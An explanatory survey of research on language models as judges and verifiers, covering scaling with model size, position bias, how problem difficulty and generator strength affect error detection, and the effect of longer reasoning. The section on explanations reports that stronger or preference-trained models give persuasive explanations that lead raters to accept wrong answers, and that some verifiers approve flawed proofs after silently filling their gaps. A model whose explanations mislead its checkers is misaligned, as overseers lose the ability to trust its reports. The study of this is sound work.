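Some of the steep rise in accuracy among the smallest models may have little to do with judgment. Cao and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if they could not extract a verdict from it, which may help explain why the smallest model scored below 50%. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had a similar problem when they tested 37 models as judges. They asked for verdicts in JSON, a standard data format, and dropped any model that produced valid JSON less than 90% of the time. This removed all but one of the models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

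### Taste and correctness

About three quarters of the *JudgeProfile* test pairs come from datasets that record preferences, mostly human ones. The overall score therefore measures agreement with those preferences more than the ability to find mistakes.

Size helped more with identifying correct answers than with predicting human preferences. Kimi K3 beats the 27B Qwen model by 6.6 points on PPE Best-of-K and 5.2 on JudgeBench, but it is a point behind on Arena and less than a point ahead on SHP. The JudgeBench gap could be due to chance because the sample has only 154 pairs. PPE Best-of-K has 627, so its result is firmer evidence. Larger models are not always better at finding the correct answer, since the 4B Qwen model beat the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on both PPE Best-of-K and JudgeBench.

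Disagreement among the labelers limits how accurate any judge can be on the preference data, as it does for reward models. The judges also disagree with one another about what matters in an answer. Cao and colleagues asked each judge to compare the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and counted a comparison only if the judge gave the same verdict in both orders of the answers. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer had more of a given quality 85.9% of the time.

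For example, someone asked for the best home workout routine. Answer A recommended talking to a doctor and a trainer, and answer B listed exercises. Nineteen judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found A more insightful. Making a judge more capable doesn't settle whether specificity or insight should count for more.

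The researchers then kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities and used logistic regression to learn how much weight each quality carried in each dataset's labels. These weights raised average accuracy, with every dataset counted equally, from 74.5% to 77.0% for Kimi K3, from 73.3% to 77.2% for Gemma 4 31B, and from 70.7% to 77.1% for Meta's 30B Muse Glimmer. Kimi K3, the largest judge, lost its lead, so part of that lead probably came from weighing the qualities in a way that happened to suit the labels.

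Reweighting lowered Kimi K3's score on JudgeBench from 93.5% to 80.5%, so it can't replace working out which answer is right. Correctness is also one of the qualities the judges perceived most differently. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but they agreed on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time.

### Small judges with an answer key

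Small models are almost as accurate as larger ones when the judge has an answer key. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the judges, wrote solutions to problems from eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the problem, the reference answer and the solution, and labeled the solution correct or incorrect. In one setting the judge had only ten tokens for its reply, and in the other it could reason for up to 8,192. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting.

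With ten tokens, the Qwen3 judges scored as follows:

| Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% |
| 1.7B | 84.1% |
| 4B | 87.6% |
| 8B | 89.0% |
| 14B | 89.5% |

The gain shrinks with each step up in model size, from 16 points to half a point. Microsoft's Phi-4 models show the same flattening. The 3.8B version scored 88.2%, and the 14B version scored 89.55%, the best individual score in the study. The older Qwen2.5 family is less regular, as its 3B and 7B models both scored about 77.5%.

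Laddha and colleagues also tested every possible jury of three drawn from the five best judges, taking the majority verdict. The best jury scored 89.61%, 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone, using three times as many model calls. The standard error is about 0.12 points, so this is not a measurable gain. The top judges mostly make the same mistakes, so a majority vote corrects few of them.

The researchers tested no judge with more than 14 billion parameters, so their experiment cannot establish their conclusion that reliable automated evaluation does not need large proprietary models. The judges also had a reference answer, which makes the task much easier than most judging, where no solution is provided.

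Plain accuracy may also overstate how well the judges perform. The two models that wrote the solutions solved 95.5% and 82.5% of the GSM8K problems, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored about 89% on that dataset. The best judges reached only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even when given the answer. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of common-sense questions. Another possible cause is mislabeling by the program that determined whether each solution was correct, which they acknowledge makes some errors. If so, those errors also partly explain the plateau near 90%.

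Size mattered more when Biskupski and Kleber tested safety judgments. In most of their 534 examples, the judge decides whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, illegal or otherwise undesirable, and a human annotator labeled each example. To pass, small models needed an F1 of at least 0.85 and larger ones needed more than 0.9. Qwen2.5 7B was the only model with 8 billion parameters or fewer to pass. Several models with at least 32 billion parameters did well, and so did Qwen2.5 14B, but the 27B Gemma 2 failed. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer small ones might do better.

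### The benchmark can hide the value of size

Small judges score almost as well as large ones on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs. The 8B version of Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, scores only about 4 points below the 70B version. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tests whether small and large judges are equally useful for choosing among many answers from one generator. Its benchmark, JETTS, covers ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters and eight generators with 6.7 to 72 billion.

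For each problem, the generator wrote ten answers. One came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and the other nine came from random sampling. The judge compared all 45 possible pairs, and the answer with the most wins became the final choice. The score is

helpfulness = (accuracy with the judge − accuracy of greedy answers) / (accuracy of a perfect judge − accuracy of greedy answers).

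A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose choices are only as accurate as the greedy answers scores 0. The 70B Skywork judge scored 0.177 and the 8B version 0.039. If greedy answers were right 60% of the time and a perfect judge could reach 80%, the 70B judge would raise accuracy to 63.5% and the 8B judge to 60.8%. Choosing at random would lower it to 56.1%. The 70B judge also scored highest in the SFR-Judge family, at 0.171, compared with 0.035 for the 8B version and 0.013 for the 12B.

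The likely reason for the difference is that RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often pick the better one by its formatting or style without checking the content. Ten answers from the same generator look much more alike. Similarly, extra size helps reward models most when the worse answer has the more attractive style.

The benefit of a larger judge on JETTS also depends on the type of task. In mathematics, judges helped more the larger they were relative to the generator, and judges about a tenth of the generator's size made the results worse on average. On instruction-following tasks, even relatively small judges helped, and size mattered less. In programming, judges of every relative size made the results worse on average. No judge reliably beat a simple majority vote on the two mathematics datasets where one was possible.

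Written critiques did not help at any size. When the generator revised its answers using feedback from SFR-Judge, it did 4.9% to 5.9% worse than the better of two simpler methods, greedy decoding and choosing among ten answers. The shortfall was only slightly smaller with the 70B judge than with the 8B one. These judges came out in 2024, before most judges were trained in long reasoning, so their scores are out of date, but the point about how test pairs are built still applies.

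*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also found that the effect of size depends on the benchmark, using Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest model to 67.8% for the largest. On PandaLM, a set of ordinary pairs on many subjects, it went from 77.9% to 76.9%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was statistically significant, and only on two of the four datasets.

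### Frontier models on a hard benchmark

JudgeBench is harder than most preference datasets because its labels depend on correctness in subjects such as mathematics and programming. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on 350 JudgeBench pairs and on MT-Bench, an older set of expert preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows twelve of the judges. The last column gives position bias, which measures how far a judge's choices on MT-Bench lean towards the answer in one position.

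| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 0.015 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.6% | 86.4% | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 83.3% | 85.4% | 0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 83.1% | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 0.094 |
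| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 69.6% | 0.013 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.192 |

The 21 judges' scores span 32 points on JudgeBench but only 6 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench but 15 points lower on JudgeBench. Over two years, OpenAI's models improved on JudgeBench from 66.7% (GPT-4o) to 75.1% (GPT-4.1) to 81.2% (GPT-5.4). All three scored between 83.0% and 83.6% on MT-Bench, so MT-Bench alone would show almost none of that improvement.

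The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 is too small to tell which is more accurate from 350 pairs. Their order reverses under Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, with Opus at 0.875 and Gemini at 0.841. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, so these models may judge more accurately with it on.

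OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the sizes of their closed models, which make up 13 of the 21 judges. The results therefore show that more capable models judge correctness better, but they can't show how much of the improvement comes from parameter count. Among the models with published sizes, size does not reliably predict accuracy. GPT-oss 120B beat the 70B Llama model by 19 points, far more than any trend in *JudgeProfile* would predict for a model less than twice the total size.

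### Checking solutions step by step

Process reward models show a similar flattening, even when the test leaves plenty of room for improvement. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained generative process reward models at three sizes. For each step of a mathematical solution, the model writes an analysis and a short program to check the step, runs the program and then gives a verdict. All three versions learned from the same 23,000 examples. These are their F1 scores on *ProcessBench*, where the verifier must find the earliest error:

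| Parameters | One judgment per step | Eight judgments per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Each model is four to five times as large as the one before it. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 17.9 points, while going from 7 to 32 billion added 2.4. The pattern is the same with eight judgments, and the 7B model with eight judgments scores higher than the 32B model does with one.

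OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on the same benchmark, so the plateau does not reflect a limit in the benchmark. It may come partly from the small training set, or from the starting models, since the 1.5B and 7B versions began as specialized mathematics models and the 32B version as a general one. Scalar process reward models gained more from size over a similar range. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, though this is still a gain of less than five points for a tenfold increase in size.

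*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more model sizes and also found diminishing returns. The researchers trained scalar process reward models from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used each one to select solutions from the same generator and measured how often the selected solution was right. Accuracy rose quickly with size among the smaller models and more slowly among the larger ones. The researchers didn't fit a formula to this trend, so the paper doesn't estimate where the gains would end.

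Their measure would flatten eventually even if the verifiers kept improving. A verifier can only select a correct solution if the generator has written one, so the generator limits the final accuracy.

Specialized training can matter more than size in beam search, where a verifier repeatedly picks the most promising unfinished solutions and the generator continues them. In JETTS's beam search tests, the best 70B judge had a helpfulness of 0.138, while a 7B process reward model scored 0.195.

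### Stronger judges and position bias

A judge can be accurate on average and still favor an answer because it comes first or second. The usual test is to show the judge each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. Its *position-flip rate* is the share of pairs for which the reversal changes the winner.

Yang and colleagues found that more accurate judges are less likely to flip, meaning to change their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. On LLMBar, the 1.7B Qwen3 judge flipped on 32.0% of its verdicts, while four much stronger judges from MiniMax flipped on between 11.7% and 14.7%. Across the eight judges in the main comparison, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957.

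Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. When a judge changes its verdict after the two responses are swapped, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. If it flips on a share f of the pairs, its average accuracy over both orders cannot exceed 1 − f/2. A flip rate of 32.0% limits accuracy to 84%, and one of 14.7% limits it to about 93%. High accuracy therefore requires a low flip rate, but judges at the accuracy levels common today can still have a lot of position bias.

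Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between the first position's share of wins and one half. A bias of 0 means no overall lean, and 0.5 means the judge always picks the same position. Very small models can lean heavily towards one position. In *JudgeProfile*, the 0.8B and 2B Qwen3.5 models chose the second answer about 80% of the time when they compared individual qualities, which would be a bias of about 0.3 on this scale.

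Among stronger judges, position bias does not follow accuracy closely. GPT-5.4 is much more accurate than GPT-5.4-mini on JudgeBench but has six times the position bias. DeepSeek V3.2 has the third-highest kappa on MT-Bench but also the third-highest position bias. Norman and colleagues had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini did.

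A judge can score near zero on this scale and still flip, because favoring the first answer on some pairs cancels out favoring the second on equally many others. The flip rate counts both, and for many judges it rises on harder material. Across 16 judges, the median was about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead had lower flip rates on JudgeBench, at 0.58 times their MT-Bench rates.

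Repeating a judgment with the responses in the same order does not reveal position bias, because a biased judge can give the same verdict each time. Qwen3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, yet it also had the highest agreement with itself of all the judges in the repeat test, at 0.992.

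## How do the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the generator change a judge's accuracy?

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognize correct answers more often when the problem is easy and miss more mistakes when a strong model made them. These results help explain why a larger judge improves accuracy much more on some benchmarks than on others.

GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each served as both generator and verifier. The problems came from twelve benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), academic knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in natural language (901). Every model attempted every problem 64 times. Difficulty was measured by a problem's average solve rate, the share of correct attempts averaged over the generators. Each verifier then checked eight of each generator's answers to a problem, half of them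 correct where possible. It had no answer key and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Why judges reject correct answers to hard problems

In all three subjects, the true positive rate rose steadily from the hardest quarter of problems to the easiest. The true negative rate showed no consistent trend.

The likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one problem, which had an average solve rate of 7.5%, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a color, and the bags match if he moves either of those two, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, thought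 Bob had to return the exact ball Alice had moved. It put the probability at 1/5, although its reasoning should have led to 1/6, and rejected the solution.

To see how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. Either most false rejections have another cause, or GPT-4.1-mini missed many of the mistakes.

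Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the idea into a formula. Suppose a judge solves a question with k possible answers correctly with probability c, and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If its wrong solutions are spread evenly over the other options, then

true positive rate = c, and

true negative rate = 1 − (1 − c)/(k − 1).

On a question with three options, a judge that always gets the answer wrong would accept no correct answers and reject half of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.25, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on their hardest natural-language problems, some of which have three options, and they give the same explanation.

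Chen and colleagues tested the formula by measuring how often a judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On research mathematics questions with five options, Claude Sonnet solved 26.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and scored 0.489 as a judge. On factual questions, it solved 56.7% and scored 0.735. The formula gives an upper limit because a judge that shares the generator's mistakes will do worse. One of the five main results exceeded this limit. The study is small, with 198 to 360 answers per task.

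When answers are open-ended, k is very large, so the formula predicts that a judge will reject almost every wrong answer. Real verifiers accept many wrong answers, so they can't always be solving the problem independently.

### Why a strong generator's mistakes are harder to catch

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues calculated the true negative rate only on problems where every generator had given at least one wrong answer. This rate fell as the generators got stronger, in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy on that generator would be below 0.59. The true positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly with the generator's strength.

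Another probability problem shows how this happens. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 (1/36) or both pick odd primes (25/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly but then also added the odd-sum case and concluded that the sum is always even. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, detected the contradiction and computed 13/18 itself. GPT-4o omitted the case where both pick 2 and answered 25/36, but made no other mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated its false claim that both numbers must be odd.

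GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors were less common in wrong answers from stronger generators. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) supports the idea that plausible wrong answers are harder to detect. A model checked wrong answers that it had not written, and its sensitivity to errors (where 0 means it cannot tell right from wrong) was 5.08 for unrelated answers, 3.07 for wrong answers that were easy to spot and 2.57 for those that were hard to spot.

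Part of the drop for Qwen2.5-72B may come from its similarity to Qwen3-32B, which the same company trained. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that filtering answers through a verifier helps less when the verifier and generator tend to produce similar solutions. *Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates the extreme case, in which a model checks its own work. On medical questions about images, the odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. This estimate adjusts for how lenient each verifier is and how often each generator's mistakes fool verifiers in general. But similarity can't fully explain the results in *Variation in Verification*, because the true negative rate also fell for verifiers from other model families.

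A judge's benchmark score depends on which models wrote the wrong answers. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to choose between a sound answer and one in which GPT-4o had inserted an error. When a different model supplied the flawed answers, the judges' accuracy changed but their ranking mostly did not, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84 on four of the study's eight measures.

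Verification is therefore most useful for weaker generators. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter each generator's 64 answers and measured the accuracy of the ones it accepted. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 points before filtering and 2.5 points after. The strongest generators gained less because GPT-4o missed more of their errors.

GPT-4o was a better verifier than Qwen2.5-7B for filtering answers, but its advantage shrank when the generator was strong and on the easiest and hardest problems. In those cases, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

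### Reasoning models and frontier models

Most of the models in *Variation in Verification* date from 2024 and early 2025, and the main experiments left out long reasoning. In additional checks, two Qwen3 models with long reasoning followed the paper's two main patterns, recognizing correct answers more often on easier problems and catching fewer errors by stronger generators. Unlike the other verifiers, they also caught more errors on easier problems. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters showed both patterns in mathematics, the only subject the researchers tested it on. The patterns also held when they told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging.

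Frontier models behave similarly on harder problems. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematicians labeled all 1,860 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest generator, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three models caught its errors most easily. But errors did not always get harder to catch as the generator got stronger. Gemini's were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions.

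The weaker verifiers in the same study accepted nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 10% of wrong ones.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap with newer models. On olympiad proofs, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the difference came from missed errors. The four open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier models did, but the rates at which the two groups rejected sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points on average.

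When GPT-OSS 120B missed an error, it had typically either repeated the flawed argument and approved it, as Qwen2.5-72B had done with the primes, or filled a gap in the proof on its own and then accepted the result. When prompted to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial, it caught gaps it had previously filled without comment, so at least some of its misses were not due to a lack of mathematical ability.

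### What the verifier's own ability predicts

Averaged over all problems, a verifier's balanced accuracy rises almost linearly with the share of problems it can solve. When Zhou and colleagues divided the problems into ten groups by average solve rate, they found three different patterns.

On medium problems, with an average solve rate of 0.4 to 0.5, a judge's balanced accuracy rises almost linearly with the share of problems it can solve itself, and the correlation is above 0.9. The increase can still be quite small. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, while a model that solved about 50% had a balanced accuracy of about 0.70.

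On hard problems, with an average solve rate of 0.1 to 0.3, balanced accuracy levels off near 0.65 in mathematics and does not rise at all in the other two subjects. In the easier half of this range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. The researchers' explanation is that even the best verifiers were not good enough at solving these problems. This seems incomplete, because for open-ended answers the formula from Chen and colleagues predicts a gain of 10 points when the solve rate rises from 40% to 60%. Qwen3-32B must be losing that gain, perhaps by accepting more wrong solutions.

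On easy problems, with an average solve rate of 0.8 to 0.9, a verifier's judging accuracy is linearly related to its own solve rate until it solves about 90% of the problems. Beyond that point, small differences in solve rate go with large differences in judging accuracy. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. Their solve rates are too close to the maximum to distinguish them, but they still differ in how well they notice subtle mistakes.

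These patterns are less certain than the two main findings. Each curve is based on only 15 verifiers, and the checks on reasoning models and the 235B model did not cover these patterns. But the patterns reappeared when the researchers estimated difficulty without an answer key, by measuring how much eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B disagreed.

Difficulty also depends on which models the solve rates come from. A problem that few of these 15 models could solve may be easy for a model from late 2026, so the plateau near 0.65 is not a limit on later verifiers.

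### How one average hides three patterns

Suppose three verifiers, A, B and C, are equally spaced in problem-solving ability. The first three rows below give invented balanced accuracies that roughly follow the patterns for hard, medium and easy problems. The other rows show the resulting accuracies on three tests with different mixes of these problems.

| Problems | A | B | C | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
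|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Medium | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Easy | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Test 1: one third of each | 0.633 | 0.700 | 0.767 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Test 2: 80% hard, 10% medium, 10% easy | 0.610 | 0.665 | 0.685 | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| Test 3: 10% hard, 10% medium, 80% easy | 0.680 | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.055 | 0.090 |

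Accuracy rises in a perfectly straight line on test 1, although only the medium problems follow a straight line on their own. The gains shrink on test 2 and grow on test 3. The verifiers are the same on all three tests, so a scaling curve fitted to one test can have the wrong shape for another.

The example assumes that half the answers in each group are correct. In practice, most answers to hard problems are wrong and most answers to easy ones are right, so a judge can look accurate just by telling easy problems from hard ones.

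Chen and colleagues measured this effect for Claude Sonnet on factual questions. Sonnet scored 0.855 when they compared correct and wrong answers across all questions, but 0.735 when they compared only answers to the same question.

### Explanations that hide mistakes

If stronger models make less obvious mistakes, their explanations may also be less helpful to someone checking their answers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* with seven generators and five benchmarks in mathematics and factual knowledge. Three language models judged whether each answer was correct, first without the generator's explanation and then with it.

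The researchers sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater's first verdict was right. Their measure, balanced verifiability, is the accuracy of the second verdict averaged equally over the four groups. A rater that accepts everything therefore scores 0.5, however accurate the generator is.

On all five benchmarks, the most accurate generators tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 77.9% and a verifiability of 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 had an accuracy of 95.9% and a verifiability of 0.569. Nearly all of the difference in verifiability came from wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that raters first rejected, they still rejected 76% of Llama's after reading the explanation, but only 26% of DeepSeek's.

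Two features of the experiment may exaggerate this difference. The raters could reason before their first verdict but not before their second, so some of the changed verdicts may come from less thinking rather than from persuasive explanations. Also, a model with 96% accuracy makes few mistakes, and these are probably on harder questions than a weaker model's mistakes. A few errors in the answer key could account for a large share of the answers marked wrong.

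One exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 90.3% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, and had the highest verifiability there, at 0.833.

Training can change verifiability even when a model's size stays the same. Zhu and colleagues tracked the 8B model Tulu 3.1 through post-training. On GSM8K, verifiability rose from 0.737 to 0.854 after training on example answers, then fell to 0.823 after training on preferences between answers. Accuracy rose at both stages. The researchers suggest that preference training makes wrong answers sound more convincing.

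The explanations did not clearly help people either. In a study using 40 MATH500 problems, nineteen undergraduates judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. A difference of this size could easily be chance in such a small study.

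## Does longer reasoning make a judge more accurate?

Longer reasoning improves a judge's accuracy most when the verdict depends on mathematics or code, and much of the gain comes from increasing reasoning from a little to a moderate amount. On other tasks, longer reasoning often doesn't improve accuracy and sometimes reduces it.

### What a judge does with the extra tokens

A judge can solve the problem itself and compare answers, as GPT-4o did with the colored balls. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) saw two other methods in the reasoning of a verifier they trained on competition mathematics. In forward checking, the verifier tests whether each step of the solution follows from the last. In backward checking, it tests whether a conclusion fits the conditions in the problem, for example by substituting a root back into an equation.

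The verifier used both forward and backward checks on a problem from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition. A sequence starts at 25/11, and each term x is followed by (x + 1/x − 1)/3. The task is to find the last three digits of the sum of the 2,025th term's numerator and denominator. According to the solution, if a term is a/b, the next one has numerator a² + b² − ab and denominator 3ab. The verifier derived these expressions from the rule for the sequence, which is a forward check. It then calculated the third term from the second, 471/825, to test the solution's claims on actual numbers, which is a backward check.

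A judge that skips this work has to rely more on how the answers look. For one pair of answers in JudgeBench, the task was to count the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. There are eight, one from each of the seven multiples of 7 and an extra one from 49. Without long reasoning, the judge chose an answer for its more detailed explanation, although that answer undercounted the factors from 49. With reasoning, the judge calculated 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the other answer.

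The example comes from *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also describes a case where reasoning did harm. On a question about a medical examination, the judge first chose the better answer, again partly for its detail. When it reasoned at length, it concluded that a different option was correct and chose the worse answer. So a judge can reach the right verdict quickly for a poor reason, and if it lacks the relevant knowledge, longer reasoning can lead it to the wrong one.

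### Switching reasoning on

Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, so researchers can test the same model both ways. Zhang and colleagues did this with three model sizes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Their prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict even with the mode off, so they compared brief reasoning with long reasoning. They also compared an ordinary 8B Llama model with a version that its developers had trained to reason.

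| Judge | Accuracy, mode off | Accuracy, mode on | Net reduction in errors | Tokens used, relative to mode off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 28% | 19.1 times |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 25% | 6.3 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 32% | 6.4 times |
| Llama 8B (two models) | 67.3% | 79.9% | 39% | 4.1 times |

The 4B model with reasoning was more accurate than the 8B model without it. Reasoning made the 1.7B model use 19 times as many tokens, but it was still less accurate than the 4B model without reasoning.

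Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy a user would gain by always picking whichever mode was right, with reasoning or without. This potential gain shrank as the models grew because larger judges made fewer mistakes without reasoning. The actual gain from turning reasoning on did not fall steadily, and was 8.3 points at 1.7B, 4.5 at 4B and 5.7 at 8B. This was between a quarter and a third of the errors at each size, so there is no sign across these three sizes that reasoning removes a smaller share of a larger judge's mistakes.

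Most of the gains were in mathematics and coding. Reasoning helped little on safety and knowledge, and in some cases it lowered accuracy. The average gain therefore depends on the mix of tasks in a benchmark. Mathematics and coding make up 48% of RewardBench, 26% of JudgeBench and 10% of RewardBench 2. The increase in token use also varied by task. With reasoning, the 4B judge used 3.4 times as many tokens as without it on a set of safety prompts, and 11.2 times as many on a set of general instructions.

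*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) gives figures for each subject. The researchers trained two kinds of judge from the same starting models and the same preference data. One kind gives its verdict immediately. The other reasons first, and it learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for choosing the better answer and −1 for choosing the worse one. These are their accuracies on RewardBench:

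| Category | 7B, immediate | 7B, reasoning | 32B, immediate | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Hard chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Average | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

At 32B, reasoning raised scores by 7.4 points in mathematics and code but lowered them by 4.0 points on hard chat, and the average gain was only 0.8. Reasoning lowered safety scores at 7B but not at 32B, and it lowered chat scores only at 32B, so it is hard to predict on which subjects it will lower scores.

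The training also changed how the judge used its tokens. The researchers searched the 32B judge's reasoning for words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and found signs of self-checking in 63% of its replies, up from 53% before training. Signs of breaking the problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. The trained judge seems to use more of its reasoning to compare the two answers and less to work through the problem directly.

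Reasoning helps on some questions and hurts on others, so a user may do better by using it only where it helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to read each question and its two answers and decide whether to use the reasoning judge. With the Llama pair, this gave 80.4% accuracy using 2.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary judge, while using the reasoning judge for every question gave 79.9% with 4.1 times as many. Letting the judge decide did not work, because the Qwen3 judges answered yes at least 99.5% of the time when asked whether they needed to reason about a question.

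### More effort from a judge that already reasons

*Reward Reasoning Model* tested the effect of longer reasoning, rather than of switching reasoning on, by limiting how many tokens its judges could use for thinking. A judge that reached the limit had to give its verdict within another 100 tokens. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit for judges of all three sizes tested: 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

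This is good evidence that cutting a judge's reasoning short makes it less accurate, but weaker evidence about whether judges would benefit from reasoning longer than they normally do. A judge that has to stop halfway through an argument may have to guess, so part of the rise in accuracy comes from letting judges finish. Once the limit exceeds the length at which a judge would stop anyway, raising it further changes nothing.

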